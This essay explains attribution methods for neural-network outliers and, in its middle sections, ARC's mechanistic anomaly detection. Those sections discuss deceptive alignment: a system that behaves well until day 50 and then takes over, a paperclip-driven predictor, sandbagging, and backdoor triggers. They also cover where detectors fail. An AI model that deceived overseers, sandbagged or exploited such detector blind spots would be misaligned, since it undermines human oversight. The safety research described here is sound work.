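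Neither calculation above explains the 7.78, because both start from the output on the mean input. Running integrated gradients from every input in D and averaging the results recovers it. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes this extension, called Expected Gradients, and a similar extension of DeepLIFT, called DeepSHAP. For the small unit, averaging over the eight kinds of input gives the third row below.

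| Method | Starting point | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times difference, for z | E[z] | 7.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 8.30 |
| Integrated gradients or DeepLIFT | output on the mean input | 7.51 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 8.20 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over D | E[h] | 7.14 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 7.78 |
| Shapley values | E[h] | 7.35 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 7.78 |
| Integrated gradients | output on (0, 0, 0) | 7.13 | 1.07 | 0 | 8.20 |

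In every row, a has by far the largest contribution, so the choice of method hardly changes the main explanation of this outlier. The smaller contributions vary more with the method. For example, c contributes 0.45 under one method and 0.29 under another with the same starting point and total, and it contributes nothing when measured from zero.

The disagreement can be much larger. For example, suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), and both are 0 in the baseline but 1 and 3 in the input. Integrated gradients credits x₁ with the whole change, since x₁ is the smaller at every point on the line after the baseline, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the uniquely right choice, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers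 have since found counterexamples. Their paper, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, offers new sets of properties that do single the method out.

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison on real models by Krishna and colleagues, which covered six methods and four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and ask researchers to report theirs. For an outlier, researchers would report at least the starting point, how they treated missing inputs, and the total that the parts add up to.

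### Carrying the split back through the layers

In a real network, a unit's inputs are mostly the outputs of other units. It is of little use to know that a neuron fired because neuron 4,017 in the layer below fired, until someone explains neuron 4,017. We can split that neuron's deviation from its mean in the same way, and so on down through the layers.

Suppose that a is the output of a lower unit, a = max(0, 4p + 4q − 4), where p and q are independent. On 10% of examples p is 1, on half of them q is 1, and each is 0 otherwise. Then a is 4 on 5% of examples, as before. DeepLIFT first feeds the baseline through the network and records every unit's activation. With p and q at their means of 0.1 and 0.5, 4p + 4q − 4 is −1.6, so the reference value of a is 0.

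On x*, p and q are both 1 and the lower-layer total is 4, a rise of 5.6. Of that rise, 3.6 comes from p and 2 from q, so p gets 64% of the credit for a and q gets 36%. One layer up, z rises by 8.7, from −0.5 to 8.2, with 8 coming from a, 0.2 from b and 0.5 from c. The ReLU scales these contributions by 8.2/8.7, to 7.54, 0.19 and 0.47. Dividing a's 7.54 between p and q in the ratio 3.6 to 2 gives p 4.85 and q 2.69. The contributions of p, q, b and c add up to 8.2.

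Shrikumar and colleagues call the general rule a chain rule for multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the change in the input that produced it. The multiplier from an input to a distant unit is found by multiplying the multipliers along each path between them and adding the products. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first paper on DeepLIFT, defines contributions between any pair of neurons, so the calculation can also stop at whichever layer is easiest to interpret.

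The two averages also differ lower down in the example, where the mean of a is 0.2 but feeding in the means of p and q gives a = 0. In a network with dozens of layers, DeepLIFT's reference for a unit may be some way from that unit's average, even if the baseline is exactly the average input.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards in a similar way but starts from the activation itself instead of a difference. Each unit divides its score among its inputs in proportion to weight times input, which Samek and colleagues compare to the conservation of current in an electrical circuit. For x*, the basic version assigns 8 to a, 1.2 to b, 0 to c and −1 to the constant. Ancona and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks this version is the same as multiplying each input by its gradient, which amounts to using a baseline of zero. LRP therefore can't credit c for being absent.

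One can also explain a hidden unit by treating it as the network's output. *Neuron Attribution*, part of the documentation for Captum, a software library for explaining networks, describes two tools that are easy to confuse. Neuron integrated gradients divides a hidden unit's change in activation among the network's inputs, so it suits the question of why the unit fired. Neuron conductance also uses the gradient of the final output with respect to the unit, so it measures how much each input affected the final output through that unit. A unit that fires at 8.2 but has no influence on anything later in the network has a conductance of zero for every input. Both tools use an all-zeros baseline unless the user supplies another. Running neuron integrated gradients on the small unit with default settings would give roughly the last row of the table above, with nothing attributed to c.

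Some recent work analyzes contributions instead of activations. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to measure how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the score of the top class for 50,000 images (*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*). They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions to find groups of channels that tend to act together, which they call modes.

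A channel's activation can't be negative after a ReLU, but its contribution can, so contributions can reveal that a very active channel is lowering the score. Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations, and modes built from contributions matched image classes more closely than modes built from activations, especially in the middle layers. Removing the 2% of channels that mattered most in the two modes closest to the class "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and barely affected accuracy on the others. The autoencoder reconstructed contributions about as well as activations (explaining 85% and 84% of the variance), so a better fit probably doesn't explain the difference.

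These contributions run from the hidden unit to the output, the opposite direction to the split of 7.78. They show which channels mattered for an image, but explaining why one of those channels fired still requires tracing it back to its inputs. Melander and colleagues then do this by mapping each mode to the parts of the image that drove it.

### Comparing with one chosen input

The mean is one of many possible contrasts. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For some questions the best answer is a single input that matches x* except in the respect of interest. For example, (0, 1.2, 0) differs from x* only in a. The unit outputs 0.2 on it, so the difference of 8 is due entirely to a.

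With language models, researchers often use a pair of prompts that differ in one word, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They record each unit's activation on both prompts and multiply the difference by the gradient of the model's answer to estimate how much the unit contributed to the change in the answer. One backward pass gives the gradients for every unit. Because the estimate relies on gradients, it becomes less reliable when activations change a lot or when many change together. Researchers can check it directly by copying a unit's activation from one prompt into the run on the other and seeing whether the answer changes.

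For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues create references by shuffling the input sequence several times, so each reference has the same letters in a different order. They then average the results across the references.

Sarpong and Commey show that the choice of baseline can completely change the attribution. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each input ½ when the baseline is (0, 0), and gives x₂ everything when the baseline is (1, 0). Each attribution is correct for its own baseline. A paired input therefore gives a more precise answer than the mean does, but to a narrower question. Comparing x* with (0, 1.2, 0) explains why the unit output 8.2 instead of 0.2, but not why 8.2 is unusual for the unit. It also gives b and c no credit because they have the same values in both inputs, so the choice of paired input limits which inputs can receive credit.

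### A clash of terms

In this literature, "global attribution" can refer to methods that explain a single input. Ancona and colleagues use "local attribution" for the effect of a tiny change in an input, and "global attribution" for the effect of an input measured from a baseline, which usually means multiplying by the input or by its difference from the baseline. Their example is a model that predicts future capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The local attributions are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar is better put in the second investment. With $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, the global attributions are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of this investor's predicted capital comes from the first.

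Captum's documentation uses the same terms, and *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) also classifies methods that split an output difference as "global". *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) calls LRP and DeepLIFT "semi-local". In the more usual sense, all of these methods give local explanations. The gradient and the contribution can still differ in sign. On x*, the gradient for c is −1, because raising c would lower the output, but the contribution of c is positive, because c is below its average.

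### The case for splitting

A split accounts for all of an activation, whereas a description of the whole unit usually leaves part of it unexplained. Integrated gradients and Shapley values always add up to the stated total. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, since giving *a* the entire 7.78 would add up just as well, but it does ensure that no large part of an activation is left out unnoticed.

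Some versions are fast enough to run on every outlier. DeepLIFT and LRP need one backward pass. In a test by Samek and colleagues on the image network VGG-16, LRP produced about 204 explanations a second, integrated gradients produced 5.8, and covering parts of the image one at a time produced 2.4. Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per explanation. Evaluating a single Shapley ordering of the pixels in a 100 × 100 image would take 10,000 runs of the network.

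The method also ignores the constant part of an input, such as that of LLaMA2-7B's massive activations. If a unit reads the position whose mean is 2,556.8, with a weight of 1, and the value there is 2,600 on a particular text, measuring from zero gives that position a contribution of 2,600, probably far larger than that of any other input. Measuring from the mean gives it 43.2, which is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know what was different about this text.

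Finally, a split can explain an input unlike those typical of D, such as (0, 9, 0), where the description "it responds to a" failed. There, a contributes −0.4 to z's deviation from its mean, b contributes 8 and c contributes 0.5, so the split identifies b as the main cause.

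## The view that an outlier is explained only if the usual causes of variation account for it

On the input (0, 9, 0), the split shows that b raised the small unit's total, but not that this is unusual. The variance of z over D is 3.33, of which a supplies 3.04, c supplies 0.25 and b only 0.04, or about 1.2%. On x*, most of the deviation came from a, which also causes every other large output in D. The split is enough to find the cause of one activation. But someone who has checked that the unit works properly on D, and wants to know whether it is working the same way on a new input, also has to compare the causes of the new activation with the usual ones.

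Paul Christiano proposed such a comparison in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Given a function f whose value varies around its mean on a dataset D, he asks how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] on a new input x* comes from the "normal reasons" that explain the variance on D, and how much comes from new ones. The function could be a single unit, but ARC mostly considers a whole AI model combined with some property of its output.

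Ordinary anomaly detection checks only whether x* itself is odd. In an interview with Filan (2023), ARC researcher Mark Xu gives the example of a factory that can't define a bad widget but can measure every widget and hold back any that lie several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Xu worries that a powerful AI system could do something harmful that looks fine on every measurement people can take, in which case they would have to check how the system arrived at its output.

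### The diamond in the vault

In Christiano's main example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. People could use the model to guard the diamond by choosing a plan for which it predicts that the cameras will show a diamond. This goes wrong if the plan lets someone tamper with the cameras or replace the diamond with a fake, because the model would predict the same pictures.

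Suppose that in D the diamond appears on camera only because it is really there. The model then predicts a specific pattern in which millions of pixels form a diamond, cameras at different angles show the same diamond, and the picture hardly changes from one frame to the next. An explanation of this pattern might rely on a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light the same way in every frame. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the explanation for D doesn't cover this case because the arrangement of atoms was not stable.

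Christiano thinks that any theft might break the explanation. If someone tampers with the cameras, they no longer record light from the diamond. Even replacing the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy would break the explanation, because the atoms normally stay in place by resisting small disturbances, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement. He suggests that if a robber did something that left the whole explanation intact, one could plausibly define that as not stealing the diamond.

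Researchers can study less exotic versions in existing language models. When a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly, the model may not have the right answer, or it may be portraying someone who doesn't know it. Christiano also proposes using backdoors to test methods. A researcher trains a model to do a task normally but to output large numbers when a hidden trigger is present. A detector then has to distinguish outliers caused by the trigger from those that occur in ordinary use.

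### The worst-case rule

A model's behaviour usually has many causes, and nobody knows in advance which of them are bad. Christiano's rule assumes only that the bad ones are rare on D, which people can try to ensure by preparing D carefully. It has five steps:

1. Explain the effect on D (here, the variance of f) as the work of several mechanisms.
2. Choose a small number ε (epsilon) that is larger than the share of the effect on D that could come from bad mechanisms.
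3. List every sub-explanation, meaning a selection of the mechanisms with the rest left out, that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect on D.
4. Find the sub-explanation on this list that accounts for the least of the effect on x*.
5. If that share is small, flag x*.

The list must include the set of all the good mechanisms, because the bad ones supply less than ε. So if every sub-explanation on the list accounts for most of the effect on x*, the good mechanisms do too, even if we don't know which they are. If any sub-explanation accounts for very little of it, the rule treats x* as suspect, though x* may still have an innocent cause.

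For example, let f = A + B, where A and B are independent, with mean zero and variances of 1 and 0.01 on D. A alone accounts for 99% of the variance of f. With ε = 0.01, the list contains A alone and A with B. The table applies the rule to two inputs with the same deviation.

| A | B | Deviation of f | Share from A alone | Share from A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 12.5% | 100% | flag |
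| 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 100% | no flag |

The output is about four standard deviations above the mean for both inputs, so the output alone can't distinguish them. The rule passes the second input even though A = 4 is very unusual for A, and it would also pass A = 400. The rule can't replace ordinary anomaly detection because it doesn't check how extreme the usual causes are.

For the small unit's z with ε = 0.05, b is the only mechanism small enough to leave out, so the list contains two sets, {a, c} and {a, b, c}. On x*, a and c account for 8.1 of the deviation of 8.3, or 98%. On (0, 9, 0), they account for 0.1 of 8.1, or 1%. The rule flags only (0, 9, 0), although the unit outputs about 8 on both inputs.

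The result depends heavily on ε. If ε were 0.01, b's 1.2% would be too large to leave out. The full explanation would then be the only entry on the list, and because it would always account for everything, the rule would never flag anything. Whoever sets ε therefore needs a good idea of how common the bad mechanisms are on D.

The rule also works badly when unusual causes cancel out. On (0, 9, 8), b raises z by 8 and c lowers it by 7.5, leaving z only 0.1 above its mean. Together, a and c account for −7.9, which means very little as a share of 0.1. Catching this input would require looking at the gap between −7.9 and 0.1 instead of a percentage.

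### What could serve as an explanation

The mechanisms in a weighted sum are its terms, but for a real network someone first has to decide what counts as a mechanism and how to measure its share. ARC admitted in 2022 that it had no adequate definition of an explanation, and named two candidates, its own heuristic arguments and Redwood Research's causal scrubbing.

A heuristic argument improves an estimate without proving anything. The first estimate treats quantities as unrelated, and each argument then corrects it using a fact or a relationship. Take the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the numbers from 101 to 120. Without calculating any roots, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, which raises the guess to 90.5, and that of √102 is 4, which lowers it back to 90. ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove that a large network will behave in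 a certain way, but it hopes that arguments of this weaker kind will explain why it does.

Covariance propagation is a simple method of this type. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it is positive when they tend to rise and fall together. The method uses the means, variances and covariances of a network's inputs to estimate those of each later layer. Suppose two units both equal p, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the next unit multiplies them together. If we assume they are unrelated, we estimate the average product as 0 × 0 = 0. Adding their covariance, which is 1, gives the correct average of 1. An explanation is then a set of covariances, and a sub-explanation keeps only some of them.

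For z, covariance propagation gives exactly the right variance, 3.33, as the sum of three terms. It is much less accurate after the ReLU. Means and variances don't capture the fact that a is 0 on most inputs and 4 on a few, so the usual approach is to treat z as normally distributed. This gives the output a mean of 0.68 and a variance of 1.06, while the true values are 0.42 and 2.66. An explanation that misses more than half of the variance on D can't meet the 1 − ε requirement. In 2022, ARC was working on backdoor detection only in the special case where covariance propagation accurately predicts the variance on the training set. A more elaborate version, cumulant propagation, also tracks quantities that describe lopsidedness and long tails.

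Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for some behaviour. A researcher replaces the activations that shouldn't matter under the hypothesis with values from other inputs in D, and checks whether the behaviour persists. Using real values from D avoids some of the objections to replacing activations with their means. For example, to test the hypothesis that only a matters to z, one keeps a and takes b and c from another input chosen at random. The average squared error is 0.58, compared with 6.66 if all three come from another input, so keeping a preserves 91% of the variation, which equals a's share of the variance. On (0, 9, 0), the same replacement gives an average z of −0.5, but the real value is 8.

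The two candidates agree on z because z is a sum of independent terms. They may not agree in a real network, though ARC expects both to face similar difficulties. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* raises the question of whether two mechanisms can be told apart with a reasonable amount of computation.

With either candidate, one can also skip the list and search directly for an explanation that accounts for the variance on D but not the deviation on x*. If the search succeeds, x* counts as anomalous. For the first input in the table above, A alone is such an explanation. This is slow because every x* needs a new search, but one could start each search from a shared explanation of D and adjust it.

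Researchers disagree about whether detecting such anomalies would be any easier than understanding the network. The main obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Suppose that two ordinary features push an activation along two perpendicular axes, and a rare, harmful feature pushes it along the diagonal between them. An activation of 0.7 on both axes could mean that the harmful feature is present at a strength of 1, or that both ordinary features are present at 0.7. Some argue that a detector has to tell these cases apart, and that anyone who can always tell whether a feature is present could easily work out its direction. If so, anomaly detection would be about as hard as interpretability in general.

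Opponents reply that a detector only needs to register that something atypical is present, not what it is or which direction it uses. Training already finds weights that read overlapping features correctly, so a similar process might find an explanation that works even though no person can understand it. Both sides present their views tentatively. The argument the opponents are answering seems stronger when a network's harmful feature closely resembles a common mixture of ordinary ones, since any detector would then need fairly precise information about both the feature and the mixture.

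### Cherry-picked explanations and small causes

The worst-case rule fails if people can choose sub-explanations too freely. Suppose the list included "A and B, except when A is above 3.9". If A follows a bell curve, this accounts for about 99.9% of the variance on D, because A is hardly ever that high. But it accounts for none of the deviation when A = 4, so the rule would flag the harmless input in the table. Someone could write a similar exception for any input, and then the rule would flag every input.

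ARC answers that choosing a sub-explanation must be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can sort individual cases arbitrarily. This is easy to enforce for A + B. For a network, enforcing it requires a type of explanation whose parts behave like terms, so the objection remains open until someone finds one.

The rule can also flag ordinary inputs if the effect has many small causes. Suppose that 100 independent mechanisms each supply 1% of the variance, and that ε is again 0.01. On x*, one of them supplies the whole deviation. The other 99 qualify as a sub-explanation because they cover 99% of the variance, but they account for none of the deviation on x*. The rule therefore flags x*, although the mechanism responsible is as normal as the others. Christiano gives a more extreme example, in which a billion equally important factors keep the diamond in view and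 ε is one in a billion.

He suggests either using a smaller ε, which requires a dataset in which bad causes are even rarer, or having the AI propose plans whose reasons for success occur about as often as they did on D. He considers these false alarms mild and manageable. They might be more of a nuisance for a neuron with thousands of inputs, most of which contribute little to its variance, but a large deviation in such a neuron would also usually have many causes.

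### Harmless novelty

Christiano considers another kind of false alarm much more serious. In his example, the diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops a robbery, or because someone tampers with the sensors. If D contains no attempted robberies, the defence is as new as the tampering, and the rule may flag both. An AI system that protects the diamond in an unforeseen way would then look as suspicious as one that deceives its owners.

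A mechanism that never varied on D contributed none of the variance, so a sub-explanation can leave it out without accounting for any less of it. The rule will then flag any input on which that mechanism contributes most of the deviation, no matter how small ε is.

It is sometimes useful for an outlier to count as unexplained. Filan asked Xu about an AI system that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Because it would follow the same plan throughout, it might never do anything mechanistically new. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behaviour during training has to include the fact that the check for day 50 always gave the same answer. When the answer changes, that part of the explanation fails, and a detector can raise an alarm without anyone knowing what the system will do next. Xu acknowledged that the same reasoning would flag a harmless system the first time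 it was used in 2024 if it had only seen dates before 2023.

Xu therefore separates two problems. If new inputs come from the same source as D, it is fine to flag everything new. If D contains a million samples and no catastrophe, anything absent from D probably occurs in no more than about one in a million inputs, so false alarms will be about that rare, and rarer still with more data. This argument fails when the new inputs come from a different source, as they usually do once a system is in use.

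For those inputs, Xu hopes that a good explanation will be general enough to cover harmless novelty. A model that uses its usual method to add larger numbers than it has ever seen is doing nothing new. Similarly, an AI journalist could report on an unprecedented coup in its usual way, but it should raise an alarm if it started inventing its reports. Filan was sceptical because an AI commanding the army during the coup would have to think about problems it had never met, and only a very general description would count this as its usual reasoning. A description that general would also count a system that always waits for a chance to seize power as doing the same thing on the day it succeeds. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

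### Using two sensors

Christiano thinks the problem of harmless novelty can't be solved with evidence from only one sensor. His reply adds a pressure plate under the diamond as a second sensor alongside the camera. One then has to explain why the camera and the plate agree, as well as what each shows. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if a clever defence stops the robber, both sensors read normally because the diamond is safe. If someone tampers with the sensors, they read normally for a different reason.

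A sub-explanation must still account for at least 1 − ε of the agreement between the sensors on D, but the rule now also requires it to account for each sensor's reading on x* separately. Among the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, the rule selects the one that accounts for the least of the agreement on x*.

After a clever defence, the sub-explanation has to include the step from the defence to the diamond being safe, or it couldn't account for either reading on x*. It also has to include the step from the diamond being safe to the sensors agreeing, because that step produces the agreement on D. Together these steps account for the agreement on x*, so the rule doesn't flag it. After tampering, a sub-explanation can include the tampering's effects on the camera and on the plate but leave out the fact that one act caused both. It then accounts for each reading but not for the agreement,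 so the rule flags x*. Christiano said that the method looked plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, but that ARC had mostly set it aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

David Matolcsi, a former theoretical researcher at ARC, doubts that this problem can be solved. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and a loyal AI system that builds its own swarm to shoot them down. He finds it hard to believe that any boundary would count tampering as abnormal and this defence as normal. He has the impression that others at ARC expect only outlandish events like this to cause false alarms, but he suspects that a robber with an unfamiliar drill might cause one too. He says nobody can really settle the disagreement without something close to a working algorithm.

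Matolcsi also examines a related idea that ARC has considered. A detector could delete parts of a plan and look for contradictory predictions, since partial tampering tends to produce them. If one deletes half the steps of an honest defence, the diamond may be stolen, but every camera will show an empty vault. If one deletes half the steps of a tampering plan, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty vault.

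He thinks the idea is clever but sees several problems. The number of ways to delete parts of a plan grows exponentially with its length, although he thinks an efficient search might deal with that. An AI system that hired people to do the tampering might leave no half-finished state to find. The idea also fails if the robber attacks the cameras too. An honest system would defend every camera, but with half its steps deleted it would defend only half of them, so the sensors would give conflicting readings and the detector would flag an honest plan. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet.

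### A model that behaves well until it can stop

Christiano hopes the method will also catch deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training only because that serves some other goal. He imagines a video predictor that selects whichever outputs lead to the most paperclips. During training, it survives best by predicting accurately, so its outputs vary only with what it has inferred about the videos. After release, deliberately wrong answers may produce more paperclips. Its outputs would then vary because of its choice of whether to predict accurately, which was constant on D, so the rule should flag them.

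Matolcsi objects that such a system produces all its outputs for the same reason, that they help it gain power. It may also have done small subversive things during training that nobody noticed, in which case D already includes some subversion and betrayal isn't entirely new.

A possible reply to the first point is that "it helps the system gain power" is too coarse to adequately explain the outputs on D. A good explanation would also need to include why accurate answers helped, and therefore that the system judged a takeover impossible at the time. That judgement changes when the system turns against its users.

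This reply is only partly convincing, because a more detailed explanation catches the betrayal but also flags more harmless changes, and nobody yet has a principled way to choose the level of detail.

### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, ARC divided its research about equally between defining heuristic arguments, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them in real networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a shift towards the more specific goal of learning about a network's outputs more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. The small unit shows how hard this can be. Covariance propagation estimated its mean output as 0.68, which is 0.26 too high, and averaging the outputs on about 40 random inputs would typically come as close.

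*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by Michael Winer of ARC, describes the conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that for any network design and level of precision, there should be a method that works from the weights and does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. Winer reports that cumulant propagation beats sampling for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because the method has to account for the structure that training adds. That year, ARC also launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random networks.

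Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and says that it is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture or found serious evidence for it, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Other researchers have built simpler detectors without first defining explanation, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that these detectors worked well on some tasks.

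Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its plan as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely true, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. He also says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

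He still expects explanations to help people refer to the causes of what they observe, but ARC has spent little time on this recently because he thinks the main bottleneck will be finding explanations at all. In the meantime, its methods would estimate the chance of observable outcomes. Asked about a chess program that sometimes plays badly on purpose, he replied that the method would never show that the program wasn't trying, only that it was less likely to win. Similarly, one could estimate the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. That estimate should jump if a model began a takeover, unless no investigation could uncover it. In that case, he accepts that researchers would have to return to the causes behind their observations.

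## The view that outliers need a likelihood or causal account

Suppose a tool predicts an office building's electricity use from the weather, the time and the day of the week, and one morning the meter reads far below the prediction. Splitting the prediction among its inputs would show the building's managers why the predicted use was so high, but not why the actual use was so much lower. Idé and Abe base their case against the standard attribution methods on situations like this one. They hold that explaining a function's value is a different task from explaining an anomaly.

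They define deviation as f(x) − y, where f(x) is a prediction and y is a separately observed value. The deviation discussed so far is a hidden unit's activation minus its mean over D, with no separately observed value. Whether their criticism applies to hidden units therefore depends on how they prove it.

### Methods that ignore the observation

Idé and Abe (2023), in *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, call a method "deviation-agnostic" if its scores don't depend on the observed value y. That is, Aᵢ(x, y) = Aᵢ(x, y + Δ) for every model, x, y and Δ, where Aᵢ is the score of input variable i. They prove that this holds for Shapley values, for integrated gradients with one baseline or many, and for LIME, which samples points near x, fits a linear model to f at those points and reports its slopes.

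Explaining the function F(x, y) = f(x) − y instead of f doesn't solve the problem, because the observation y doesn't affect the attributions to the inputs x. Integrated gradients use the rate at which F changes with each input, and subtracting y doesn't alter that rate. Shapley values use differences between two expected values of F, and subtracting y shifts both by the same amount. In LIME, subtracting y shifts every sampled value of F equally, which changes the fitted model's intercept but not its slopes.

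They illustrate the result with f(x₁, x₂) = 2cos(πx₁)cos(πx₂) at the point (½, 0). There f is 0, so an observation of 1 or −1 is an anomaly and an observation of 0 is not. The table gives each method's scores for x₁ and x₂.

| Method | y = 1 | y = 0 | y = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| LIME | −6.28, 0 | −6.28, 0 | −6.28, 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | −2, 0 |
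| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | −0.67, 2.67 | −0.67, 2.67 | −0.67, 2.67 |
| Likelihood compensation | −0.17, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.17, 0 |

### Likelihood compensation

The last row shows the alternative that Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*. They look for the smallest change to the inputs that would make the observation likely. If the errors of f follow a bell curve with variance σ², the correction δ is the one that minimises

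[y − f(x + δ)]² / 2σ² + ½λ‖δ‖² + ν‖δ‖₁

The first part is small when the model's prediction at the corrected input is close to the observation. The second and third parts penalise large corrections, through the sum of their squares and the sum of their absolute sizes respectively. The third also pushes small corrections to exactly zero. The user chooses λ and ν. On a graph of f, the usual deviation is the vertical gap between the observation and the curve, and δ is the horizontal gap. In the example, an observation of 1 would have been normal if x₁ had been 0.17 lower.

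Which correction is "smallest" depends on the penalty. Suppose we used the small unit's formula z to predict a meter reading, and on x* it predicted 8.2 but the meter showed 6.2. If we minimise the sum of the absolute corrections, we lower a by 1 and leave b and c alone. If we minimise the sum of their squares, we lower a by 0.67 and b by 0.33 and raise c by 0.33.

The method needs neither the model's internals nor its training data. It estimates σ² from other test samples and finds the correction δ in small steps, using gradients estimated by slightly changing the inputs. A later version, generative perturbation analysis, gives a probability distribution for each correction instead of a single number.

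### Tests on house prices and an office building

In a set of 506 Boston house-price records, likelihood compensation gave the most anomalous district a negative correction to the number of rooms, meaning that its homes had too many rooms for such a low price. LIME gave rooms a positive score because prices generally rise with rooms, but that doesn't explain the low price. In Californian data, the most anomalous area had unusually large households. Every method that took the prediction model into account gave household size a score near zero, because household size barely affects house values there. Likelihood compensation pointed mainly to income, which was too low for the area's house values.

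Idé and Abe also compared each method's top quarter of inputs, ranked by absolute score, with that of likelihood compensation for the five largest outliers in each of three datasets. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, LIME scored between 0.80 and 1.00 and Shapley values between 0.67 and 0.80. The signs matched less reliably, with LIME scoring 0.48 on the Californian data. So the deviation-agnostic methods often find the same inputs as likelihood compensation, and the theoretical objection matters most to someone who wants to know in which direction an input was wrong. The comparison can't show which method is right, because it uses likelihood compensation as the reference.

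Their most practical test used a month of hourly records from an office building in India. A commercial tool predicted the building's energy use from 12 variables, and its predictions were badly wrong on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October. Around 19 October, likelihood compensation gave large corrections to the time of day and the variables for Saturday and Sunday, as if a weekday had behaved like a weekend. Both 2 and 19 October were national holidays. LIME showed much the same weekly pattern throughout the month.

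The example also shows a limitation, because the real cause, a public holiday, wasn't among the model's inputs, so no correction to those inputs could identify it. A person had to recognise that "looks like a weekend" meant a public holiday.

### Why the argument mostly fails for a hidden unit

For the small unit on x*, the function's output and the observed value are both 8.2. Their difference is zero on every input, so likelihood compensation would correct nothing.

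The objection still fails if the mean is used as the missing y. Shapley values and averaged integrated gradients divide f(x) minus the mean of f among the inputs. Idé and Abe criticise this "increment" because it has no necessary connection with a failed prediction. But for a hidden unit, the increment is the deviation people want to explain, here 7.78. Subtracting a constant mean from h leaves the contributions unchanged, as the proofs require, and they still add up to the right total.

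One could still use likelihood compensation to find the nearest input on which the unit gives its mean output of 0.4225. With the penalty on the absolute sizes of the changes, the correction lowers a from 4 to about 0.11 and leaves the other inputs unchanged, so it picks out a, as the split does. But no input in D has a = 0.11. Idé and colleagues allow for this by letting the user penalise corrections that lead to impossible inputs.

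Their argument does apply when a second model predicts the unit's activation, as in tests of global descriptions. Suppose we turn the description "it responds to a" into the predictor 0.05 + 1.8625a, which gives 7.5 when a = 4. The unit's real output of 8.2 is then an observation that differs from the prediction. Because a is the predictor's only input, likelihood compensation would explain the difference by correcting a to about 4.38. It couldn't attribute the difference to b or c, which the description omits, just as the energy tool omitted holidays.

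A different weakness remains, which is that the split doesn't show whether a deviation is unusual. Suppose a were 4 on 52.5% of examples and −4 on the rest. Its mean would still be 0.2, so the split of z on x* would still be 7.6, 0.2 and 0.5. But a = 4 would now be the more common value, and the deviation of 8.3 would be only about one standard deviation. The split uses D only for the means of the inputs, so it can give the same result for an outlier and an ordinary activation.

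### Measuring improbability instead of distance

Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, start from how improbable a value is. Their scores have the form

S(x) = −log P{g(X) ≥ g(x)}

where g is any function that orders values from ordinary to extreme and P is the probability over the reference data. If g is the value itself, S measures how rarely anything so high occurs. If g is the distance from the mean, S measures how rarely anything so far from the mean occurs, so the mean can still serve as the reference point. The logarithm makes rare events score high: with natural logarithms, a 5% event scores 3.0 and a 1% event 4.6.

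The small unit outputs 8.2 or more on 1.25% of D, or one input in 80, so x* scores 4.38. An output of 8.2 is 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, and if the outputs followed a bell curve, a value that high would occur about once in a million inputs.

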